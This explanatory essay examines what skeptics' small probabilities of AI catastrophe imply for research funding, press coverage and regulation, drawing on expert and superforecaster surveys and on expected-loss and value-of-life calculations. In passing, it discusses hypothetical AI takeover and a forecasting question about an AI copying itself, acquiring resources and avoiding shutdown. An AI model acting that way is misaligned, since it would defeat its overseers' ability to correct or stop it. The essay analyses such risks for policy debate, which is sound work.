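# What skeptics' own probabilities of AI catastrophe imply for funding, press coverage and policy

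## The argument from a skeptic's own number

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, defined here as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. Many other people who have studied the case for this view find it unconvincing. Yet few of these skeptics put the chance at zero, and when pressed for a figure, many say a tenth of a percent, one percent or more. Philosophers, forecasters and policy analysts disagree about what such small probabilities imply for research funding, press coverage and government officials' time. People can debate this without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

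Suppose a computer scientist is asked whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century and answers, "Probably not, perhaps one in a thousand." The one in a thousand is a residual probability, the chance of catastrophe that a person still assigns after judging that it will probably not happen. Most listeners will hear the "probably not" and count the scientist among the unworried. This section is about what giving the number commits the scientist to.

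A skeptic's probability of AI catastrophe may imply nothing if the skeptic does not mean it. One skeptic in *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, a self-described member of the "low percent x-risk community" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse with no recovery), raises this doubt about their own estimate. The skeptic can list specific ways for things to go wrong, such as a powerful system trained toward the wrong goal or a person who builds a destructive system on purpose, and the probabilities add up to a low total. But the skeptic wonders whether each one rests on a good argument or only on a reluctance to write down a zero. A number that comes only from that reluctance is more a courtesy than a belief, and little follows from it. The argument below is for skeptics who believe the number they give.

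### Credence, expected loss and risk reduction

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Beliefs vary in strength. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person is nearly certain of being alive, fairly confident of living until next month's conference, and less confident that the talk there will go well. The scientist's "one in a thousand" is a credence of 0.001. It is not a frequency calculated from past AI catastrophes, because there have been none.

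According to Stacker, American insurers received 0.28 fire and lightning claims a year for every 100 homes they covered between 2014 and 2018, and the average claim was $79,785. The expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so for one home it was 0.0028 × $79,785, or about $223 a year. A homeowner who says "my house will probably not burn down this year" is almost certainly right, but still has good reason to pay something like $250 a year for fire cover, though not $5,000.

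Insurance pays out after a fire but does nothing to prevent one, so a smoke alarm is a better example of prevention. Working alarms reduce the risk of dying in a home fire by 60%, according to National Fire Protection Association figures in Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024). Suppose, for illustration, that a household without an alarm faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of a death by fire over some period. An alarm lowers that to 0.4 in 10,000, so the household's money buys only the risk reduction of 0.6 in 10,000. In general, lowering the probability of a harm of size *L* from *p* to *q* is worth (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

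The same arithmetic applies to the scientist. A 0.001 chance of an event that kills a tenth of 8 billion people is an expected loss of 800,000 lives. A research program that cut that risk by one hundredth, from 0.001 to 0.00099, would save 8,000 lives in expectation. The number of lives a program saves depends on how much it reduces the risk, not only on the size of the expected loss.

The amount worth spending on AI safety, the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, depends on how much of the risk that work removes. If someone values humanity's survival at a quadrillion dollars and puts the chance of losing it to AI at one in a thousand, eliminating the whole risk would be worth a trillion dollars. No one knows how to do that, so the same reasoning supports spending less than a trillion. For work that removes one hundredth of the risk, it supports 10 billion.

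### The premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. Informed skeptics hold a residual probability of AI catastrophe that is not negligible.
2. The harm would be very large.
3. Some available effort would lower the probability.
4. No rival use of the same resources does more good.
5. Present allocations fall short of what premises 1 to 4 warrant.

Therefore, more attention is due.

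Published versions of the argument tend to be shorter. In his post *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) makes what he calls an "ultra-minimal" case. He argues that humanity will sooner or later build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far outstrips human abilities, and that reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1% chance of this happening within five years. The stakes are very high, and no one can be confident that humanity would long survive it. Even if progress is slower, people could gradually lose control over their own affairs. Chappell concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions, because we should not neglect credible near-term risks of this kind.

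Chappell's 1% is the chance that a technology arrives which humanity might not survive, not the chance of catastrophe itself. A skeptic who accepts that figure and thinks superintelligence would have a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe should put the overall risk at one in a thousand, the same as the computer scientist's original figure.

In *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* (2022), the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda made a similar case to the effective altruism movement ("EA"), whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Nanda argued that a 1% chance of AI causing human extinction within one's lifetime is enough to justify working on the problem, because of the harm to people now alive. The argument does not depend on giving great weight to people in the distant future, which Nanda does not do.

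Both versions rely on the rule of thumb that the more damage a risk could do, the less probable it needs to be to deserve serious treatment. The philosopher Huw Price put this rule into a slogan in *Big bang, low bar* (2023). On its own, it supports only premises 1 and 2. Looking into a risk costs little, but justifying heavy spending on it also requires the other three premises, and most of the disagreement is about those.

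### Where the objections fall

One objection to the argument is that the skeptic's number is worthless. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue along these lines in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They describe such estimates as speculation that people launder "through pseudo-quantification." They point out that governments have to prioritize and do not worry much about alien invasions. If they are right, premise 1 may be true as a report of what skeptics say, but it gives officials no basis for action.

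Others think the number is too high. One reader who answered Chappell put the chance of superintelligence in any given decade at far less than 1%, arguing that current language models lack abilities it would require, so progress on them is little evidence that it is near. Another reader, using fairly cautious assumptions, started with a 25% chance of advanced AI within a hundred years, spread it evenly to get 2.5% per decade, then divided the coming decade's share by five, which still left 0.5%. The calculation is crude, and the even spread is only an assumption, but it shows how hard it is to reach a tiny number without being very confident about something.

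A critic can also grant premises 1 and 2 but refuse to multiply them together, on the grounds that doing so is a "Pascal's mugging". In such a mugging, a minuscule chance of an astronomical payoff overrides every ordinary consideration. Nanda partly answers this by pointing out that even people who reject the formal theory of maximizing expected value want bridges and planes to have failure rates far below 0.1%.

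Premise 2 is the least disputed. Nanda acknowledges that literal extinction is a demanding standard, since even people in bunkers and nuclear submarines would have to die. But a catastrophe that fell well short of extinction would still be enormous.

Premise 3 is much easier to challenge. The reader who thought Chappell's probability too high also argued that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that does not yet exist, and that most of what passes for AI safety research has no measurable effect on the risk. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne raise a more unsettling objection in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* They do not deny the danger, but they worry that safety measures may let developers build more powerful systems before something fails, so that the eventual failure does more damage. On that view, *p* − *q* might be positive for small accidents and negative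 for the large ones that matter here.

Premise 4 is disputed by critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI is already causing, and by those who would rather spend the money on poverty or disease. Whether premise 5 is true depends on the date. Chappell's critic argued that AI risk is no longer neglected, because major companies, governments and universities already devote large sums to it. Two skeptics who assign the same probability to catastrophe could disagree about this, and a skeptic could change their mind about it from one year to the next without changing their probability.

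That critic added that even a 1% chance in the next decade would change nothing, since the work would still be neither tractable nor neglected. This position is consistent. The reply to it defended the probability but did not assess whether the research works. Answering an objection to premise 3 requires evidence about what the research has achieved, which a probability cannot provide.

### Why start from the opponent's number

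Debates about AI risk often stall because each side rejects the other's estimate. Starting from the skeptic's own figure avoids this, even when the person making the argument believes the risk is far higher. Nanda put the chance that AI causes extinction at 10 to 20%, but he built his case on 1%.

John Locke described the technique in 1690 as confronting an opponent with what follows from "his own principles or concessions." He called it *argumentum ad hominem*, a phrase most people now use for a personal attack. The philosopher David Hitchcock writes in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* that Galileo used the same label for arguments whose premises the opponent accepted and the arguer did not.

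Locke also saw that arguing this way can promote agreement but does not bring anyone closer to the truth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The argument from a skeptic's own number is therefore no evidence that AI is dangerous. If the real risk is zero, everyone who accepts the conclusion will have wasted some resources, though reasonably, given what they believed.

The argument also applies only to people who hold the number and accept the other premises. Someone whose honest credence is one in a hundred million can ignore it, as can someone at one in a thousand who thinks no available effort would help. A skeptic who dislikes the conclusion can lower their stated number. This is reasonable if they have found a reason to think catastrophe less likely, but if they lower it only to avoid the conclusion, they probably still believe the old number.

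### Two stronger claims

A skeptic can accept all five premises and support more funding while still expecting no catastrophe in the next fifty years, much as most people who buy fire insurance never make a claim for a fire. People on both sides sometimes confuse this argument with the claim that catastrophe is likely, but the premises don't require that.

The argument also doesn't show that AI risk should come before every other problem. Nanda accepts that a person could agree about the danger and still consider climate change, global poverty or factory farming a bigger problem. Chappell writes in a footnote to his post that there is plenty of room to disagree about the right response, and that he is addressing people who claim not to think AI safety is worth discussing at all.

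Premise 4, which says that no rival use of the resources does more good, is consistent with this because it concerns only the next dollar or hour. A foundation might consider malaria the more important problem and have already paid for the cheapest and most effective malaria programs. Its next million dollars might then do more good on AI safety, where some inexpensive projects still lack funding, even though malaria deserves the larger budget overall. Whether the premise holds also depends on the options open to the decision maker. A science agency with a fixed computing budget cannot spend it on bed nets, so its best alternative is some other computing research.

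### Money, news space and officials' time

"More attention is due" is vague, because attention comes in several forms and a probability of one in a thousand has different consequences for each.

Money is the simplest case. A funder can divide it as finely as it likes, so it can give a little to AI safety this year and adjust the amount next year depending on results. A small probability can therefore translate into a small share of a budget. Most of the loss from a mistake also falls on the funder, or on its donors or taxpayers. The skeptic's number mainly helps a funder decide how much to give.

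News space is also limited, so a page on AI catastrophe takes space from another story. Coverage also shapes what readers believe. A newspaper that ran a front-page story every week about a one-in-a-thousand danger could leave its readers thinking the danger was one in three, even if every sentence was accurate. Never mentioning the danger would lead them to underestimate it. So a skeptical editor has to decide both how much to publish and how to convey the odds. The same low probability can be a reason to run the story and to keep alarm out of the headline.

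Officials' time is scarcer than money, since a legislature can pass only so many laws in a session. The time they spend on a risk also tends to lead to rules, which are coercive. When a government requires a license or bans a product, it burdens people who never agreed to the estimate behind the decision, including some who think the probability is zero. Many rules are also hard to apply in small amounts. For example, a company either needs a license before it can release a system or it does not. A funder can respond to a small probability with a small grant, but a regulator often has to decide whether the risk reduction justifies the whole burden of the rule. A skeptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a thousand could consistently want the government to hire people who understand the risk and still oppose a licensing law.

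## What informed skeptics say the probability is

The argument's first premise is that informed skeptics still assign a non-negligible probability to AI catastrophe. Surveys can test this because it is a claim about what people believe. Researchers have asked AI scientists and skilled forecasters for their probabilities several times since 2016, and the answers vary widely, partly because the questions were different.

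The most recent answers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make monthly forecasts about AI (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025). The organizers also survey members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalist forecasters with a measured record of high accuracy on short-range questions.

In the panel's ninth wave (May 19 to June 10, 2026), the organizers asked forecasters how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines this as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters gave separate answers for different speeds of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical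 tasks.

Assuming slow progress, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. (The median is the middle answer, with half the experts above it and half below.)

These forecasts are conditional, so an expert who answers 10% for the rapid scenario may still think rapid progress unlikely. An overall probability weights each figure by the chance of its scenario. Someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance and uses the slow-progress figure for everything else gets 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%, while someone who rules out rapid progress gets 2%.

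The 2% figure is more useful for testing premise 1 because it is based on the slow scenario, and many skeptics expect AI to improve slowly. But that scenario only describes AI in 2030. More powerful systems could arrive in the following seventy years, which is probably why the median rises from 0.08% to 2% over the century.

Even the 10% is well below the most worried specialists' estimates. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That outcome is more extreme than the catastrophe the panel considered, so the two groups disagree by more than the difference between 10% and 25%.

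Panelists thought smaller disasters were more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. So a forecaster can think a smaller AI disaster likely and a global catastrophe unlikely, and superforecasters seem to hold both views especially often. But the institute's summary doesn't include a superforecaster median for the catastrophe question, so the best evidence of their views on it comes from 2022 and 2023.

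### The 2022 tournament

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The organizers gave prizes for good written explanations.

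Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so for long-range questions the organizers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for accurately predicting what other forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to think carefully, but it doesn't test their answers against what actually happens.

The tournament asked about AI catastrophe, using the same threshold as LEAP, and about extinction caused by AI, which the organizers defined as a human population below 5,000. The median superforecaster put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%. For extinction, superforecasters gave 0.38% and AI experts gave 3%.

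Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, so their medians are imprecise. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, cites 95% confidence intervals of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' extinction forecast and 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts'. The ranges overlap slightly, and the real gap between the two groups could be much smaller or much larger than the medians suggest.

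Four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. Karger and colleagues argue that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if they had looked for confirmation of what they already thought. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, when they could be proved wrong. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

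### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The stalemate may have persisted because the two sides had not spent enough time on each other's arguments. To test this, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people in April and May 2023, chosen because they disagreed. The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts, whom the researchers found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

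Few people fit the description "informed skeptic" better than the 11 in this project. The participants read background material and argued online and by video for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarize the other's case well.

The researchers asked participants for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median skeptic began at 0.10% and finished at 0.12%, or about 1 in 830. The median concerned participant fell from 25% to 20%, though not necessarily because of the skeptics' arguments. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

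The study defined existential catastrophe strictly, as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover would not count if the AI systems ran a booming economy and kept two million people alive. When the researchers asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median skeptic's answer rose to 1%, while the concerned group gave 32%.

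Both the skeptics and the concerned group expected powerful AI. The median probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group. The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The groups also disagreed about how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone and how well society would respond to the danger. Many skeptics still described their own probabilities of catastrophe as worryingly high.

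Part of the disagreement was about timing. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median date of 2045 and the skeptics 2450. The researchers also asked for the probability, over the next thousand years, of a wider set of bad outcomes that included extinction, a 50% fall in population and a collapse in human well-being. The skeptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%.

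Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The skeptics said real demonstrations of danger would persuade them more than theory would. Still, judging by these figures, a skeptic's estimate will probably not change dramatically in the next few years.

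### The survey of AI authors

The largest body of data comes from people who build AI. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. Their main question was how likely AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The 1,321 researchers who received this version of the question gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

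The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. But Kauk warns that the models were probably repeating their training data, which includes polls like this one.

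In another part of the survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Under that assumption, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Even 5% is about fifty times the probability given by the scientist in the opening example.

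Grace ran the survey again in 2024, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes the results as "coming soon." Researchers were still using the 2023 figures when Kauk published in November 2026. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although respondents' forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. It isn't obvious why the risk estimate didn't change too. One possibility is that many people say "5%" when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out."

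### Skeptics with much smaller numbers

Some prominent skeptics think the probability of AI catastrophe is lower than the argument requires. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has declined to give an exact figure but has said that AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid. That implies a probability this century of less than about one in a million, or 0.0001%. In 2021 the philosopher David Thorstad put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million.

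At least a tenth of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 even lower than Thorstad did. Six answered exactly zero, according to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*. Among the nonzero estimates, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, which describes hardly any individual forecaster's view.

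Other skeptics don't give numbers. Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, has called extinction "pretty unlikely" but rated the chance of an AI-caused disaster on the scale of COVID-19 as fairly high. Narayanan and Kapoor, as the previous section described, reject such estimates altogether. A survey of probabilities leaves these people out, and they are probably more skeptical on average than the people who answer.

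So premise 1 is true of many informed skeptics, but not all. For someone who puts the probability at one in five million, the argument would require a far larger harm or a far cheaper remedy than for someone who puts it at one in a thousand.

### The effect of the event and the deadline

Reports of these surveys often compare different groups' numbers without mentioning that the groups answered different questions. The table below gives each median with the event and deadline it refers to.

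| Group and year | Event caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Other deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress, 2026 | Same | 1% | 5% | 10% | |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Same | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Same | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | |
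| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Population below 5,000 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Same | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | |
| Collaboration skeptics, 2023 | Extinction or million-year collapse | | | 0.12% | |
| Collaboration concerned group, 2023 | Same | | | 20% | |
| Collaboration skeptics, 2023 | More than 60% of people die within five years | | | 1% | |
| Collaboration concerned group, 2023 | Same | | | 32% | |
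| Collaboration skeptics, 2023 | Wider set of bad outcomes | | | | 30% (1,000 years) |
| Collaboration concerned group, 2023 | Same | | | | 40% (1,000 years) |
| AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | | | | 5% (no deadline) |
| David Thorstad, 2021 | Existential catastrophe | | | | 0.00002% (2070) |

In the tournament, superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%, about eight times as high. For catastrophe, the superforecasters' figure was 2.13%, nearly six times their figure for extinction, and the experts' was 12%. Comparing the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe with the experts' figure for extinction would wrongly suggest that the groups roughly agreed. The reverse comparison, 0.38% with 12%, would greatly exaggerate the gap between them.

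Deadlines matter at least as much. The experts' median probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, 37 times by 2050 and 8 times by 2100. In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe this century at 0.12%, and that of a wider set of harms over a thousand years at 30%. That 250-fold difference is larger than the 170-fold difference between the collaboration's two groups on existential catastrophe this century.

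Some disagreement remains after these adjustments. The skeptics gave a 1% probability that 60% of humanity would die by 2100, while the concerned group gave 32%. The researchers chose these participants because they disagreed, so the gap is wider than one would expect between a typical AI expert and a typical superforecaster.

Part of the remaining gap may exist because the two camps in 2022 were mostly imagining different speeds of AI progress. LEAP's experts gave almost the same probability of catastrophe by 2100 as the 2022 superforecasters when they assumed slow progress, and came close to the tournament's AI experts when they assumed rapid progress. The adversarial collaboration is evidence against this being the full explanation, since its two groups gave powerful AI nearly the same chance of arriving by 2100 and still disagreed about the risk.

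The argument from a skeptic's own number should usually use the probability of catastrophe rather than extinction, because a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be bad enough to justify some effort at prevention. A skeptic who says "one in a thousand" often means extinction. If the same person considers catastrophe five times as likely, as superforecasters did, their residual probability for premise 1 is half a percent.

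### Who chose to answer

People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried about it than people who don't. In an extreme example, the organizers of an event at Harvard University asked the audience a question adapted from the 2023 author survey before the discussion began, and the median answer was in the 40–60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference from the AI researchers' 5% to the audience's self-selection, along with changes in the question and the more than two years that had passed.

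The tournament had a milder form of the same problem. Some 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and effective altruists tend to worry about AI more than most people do. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been the ones who found the subject most important. Both facts suggest that the AI experts' medians were too high to represent their field, but they give less reason to doubt the superforecasters' lower figures.

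Critics have made a similar complaint about the author survey. Its results led to headlines in January 2024 about a 5% chance of human extinction, and to a rebuttal in Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers Grace's team contacted took part. The team tried to limit bias by paying respondents and describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress." Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction.

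In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is the best evidence against a large bias, because it means worried enthusiasts alone can't account for the overall figure. Nobody knows, however, what the 85% of researchers who didn't respond would have said.

Premise 1 can hold despite a fair amount of selection bias, because it requires only that a good number of informed people who reject alarm still give a figure like 0.1% or 1%, not that the average AI researcher puts the risk at 5%. The studies found such people even in groups whose members were free to answer zero.

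### Percentages and odds

The format of a question can affect the answer more than who is asked. The organizers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed college graduates, some of whom gave the risk as a percentage. Others first read examples of unlikely events, such as dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000), and then stated the risk in the form "1 in X." The median was a few percent in the first group and less than one in ten million in the second, almost a million times lower.

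If skeptics' numbers are this unstable, premise 1 is doubtful. A person who says "1%" might say "one in a million" after a short reminder of what one in a million looks like. Percentages seem to lead people toward whole numbers between 1 and 99, so even a skeptic who wants to say "almost certainly not" may see no option smaller than 1%.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that the effect distorts the author survey. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% would be more likely to round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably come across other small probabilities, gave answers at least as high as everyone else's. The effect has also appeared only once, among members of the public, and nobody has shown that the "1 in X" answers are more accurate.

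These are good defenses of the 5% median, but they don't help much in estimating skeptics' probabilities. AI Impacts concedes that many of the survey's 0% and 1% answers might be better expressed as tiny fractions of a percent. That makes little difference to the overall median but matters a great deal here, because the skeptics are the people who gave those answers.

Superforecasters are probably less affected by question format, since they work with probabilities regularly and many of them gave answers far below 1% without any prompting. But the organizers did not repeat the format experiment on them. The tournament's background material may also have pulled answers toward 5%, because four of the seven earlier estimates of AI risk it listed were 5%. If so, the effect on superforecasters wasn't very strong, since their median for extinction was below 0.5%.

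The public's estimates vary between surveys. In the tournament's public survey, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organization, describes earlier polling in which the median American gave about 15%, although the most common answer was around 1%.

AI researchers have been inconsistent too. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned some of the researchers they surveyed a narrower version of the extinction question, which counted only catastrophes caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems." Extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction by any route, yet the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. Describing a specific way for things to go wrong apparently makes the outcome seem more likely. An effect of that size could raise a skeptic's estimate from 0.5% to 1%,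 but not from one in ten million to 1%.

Skeptics can run the format test on themselves by comparing their estimate with familiar odds. Someone who has said "1%" can ask whether an AI catastrophe seems about as likely as drawing one marked card from two decks shuffled together, and far more likely than being struck by lightning. If it doesn't, the 1% didn't reflect what they believed.

### The forecasters' record

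By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the organizers compared them with the forecasts. Four of these questions were about AI. Three concerned benchmark scores, and the fourth was about when an AI would first reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high-school students. AI did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across the four questions, superforecasters had given the correct outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

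The rest of the review makes it harder to argue that the superforecasters are also wrong about catastrophe. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. A rule that predicted no change did better than the typical individual forecaster, partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen. The skeptics' assumption that the world changes slowly is sensible for most questions over a two-year period, but it failed on AI.

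The review also found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-range risk. Short-range accuracy is therefore no guide to whose probability of catastrophe to trust, and a skeptic can't defend 0.1% simply by pointing out that superforecasters have a good record.

The superforecasters have since come to expect faster AI progress. In 2022, their median probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, by 2050 was about 20%. In April and May 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, their median date was 2047, which implies a chance of roughly 40% by that year. The two questions define AGI differently, but the change is large. The Forecasting Research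 Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also shows that over nine months superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's overall impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did.

A skeptic whose low number depended on slow progress should therefore have raised it. Superforecasters in the tournament more than quadrupled their probability of extinction from AI by 2100 when they assumed that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070, and LEAP's experts gave a probability five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Either adjustment would raise a probability of 0.1% to around 0.5%. Skeptics like the 11 in the adversarial collaboration, who gave 0.12% even though they already expected powerful AI this century, have less reason to raise theirs.

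## What a small probability of catastrophe costs in expectation

The 11 skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%. To act on this estimate, a government would have to compare the risk with other dangers it spends money on, such as road accidents and epidemics. It could do this by converting the probability into an expected loss, first in deaths and then in dollars.

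### The value of a statistical life

People trade money against small risks of death all the time, though most would refuse to put a price on their own life. They pay more for a car with better airbags, or take a dangerous job because the wages are higher. Economists use these choices to calculate the value of a statistical life, which governments use to price small reductions in the risk of death.

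Suppose 10,000 roofers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year in return for $1,000 more pay. Together they receive $10 million and can expect one additional death. The value of a statistical life among them is therefore $10 million, though this doesn't mean any of them would agree to die for that amount.

American agencies rely mainly on wage studies of this kind, while European agencies tend to ask people what they would pay, according to Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 as prices and incomes have grown. A round $10 million is therefore cautious for the United States.

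The method works best for risks of around 1 in 10,000, the size researchers usually study. A 1% risk is a hundred times larger. The dollar values are less reliable at higher probabilities because people don't have enough money to keep paying at the same rate as the risk grows.

### Deaths and dollars

Most existential catastrophes, as the collaboration defined them, would kill nearly everyone. With about 8 billion people in the world, a 0.12% chance of such a catastrophe is an expected loss of about 9.6 million lives. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 0.12% risk of death is worth $12,000 (0.0012 × $10 million) for one American and about $4.1 trillion for all 340 million.

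The table repeats the calculation for the superforecasters' 0.38% and for 1%. The last column divides each person's risk of death evenly over the 74 years to 2100.

| Event caused by AI by 2100 | Probability | Expected deaths worldwide | Value per American | Yearly risk of death per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or million-year collapse (collaboration skeptics) | 0.12% | 10 million | $12,000 | 1.6 |
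| Population below 5,000 (tournament superforecasters) | 0.38% | 30 million | $38,000 | 5.1 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years (collaboration skeptics) | 1% | At least 48 million | At least $60,000 | At least 8.1 |
| Everyone dies (for comparison) | 1% | 80 million | $100,000 | 13.5 |

For the collaboration's skeptics, the expected loss from a catastrophe that kills more than 60% of humanity is about five times the expected loss from an existential catastrophe. If only people alive today count, most of the deaths these skeptics should expect come from disasters that leave survivors.

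These sums are the value of removing the whole risk. A program that removed one hundredth of the 0.12% risk would be worth $120 per American, or about $41 billion. Some economic models of optimal spending produce larger sums. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner facing a risk of about 1% would give up at least 10% of consumption every year in exchange for certainty that AI would turn out well.

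Government analysts would also discount the benefits, because most of them are decades away. Shulman and Thornley report that American agencies use rates between 2% and 7% a year. If the risk is the same every year until 2100, the $12,000 falls to about $4,800 at 3% and $2,300 at 7%. Rising incomes offset some of this, since richer people pay more for safety.

Counting only people now alive also lowers the number of deaths, because many of them will have died of something else before any catastrophe happens. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rounds the average remaining lifetime of the world's population to 40 years. If the risk is spread evenly over 74 years, only about half of today's people would be alive at the time of the catastrophe, on average, and the 10 million falls to about 5 million. The other victims would be people born between now and then. Few people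 who doubt that we have duties to future generations would ignore the deaths of children who are going to be born anyway, so 10 million is probably the more useful number.

### The comparison with road deaths

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that 36,640 people died in traffic crashes in the United States in 2025, 6.7% fewer than in 2024 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). That is about 10.8 deaths per 100,000 people.

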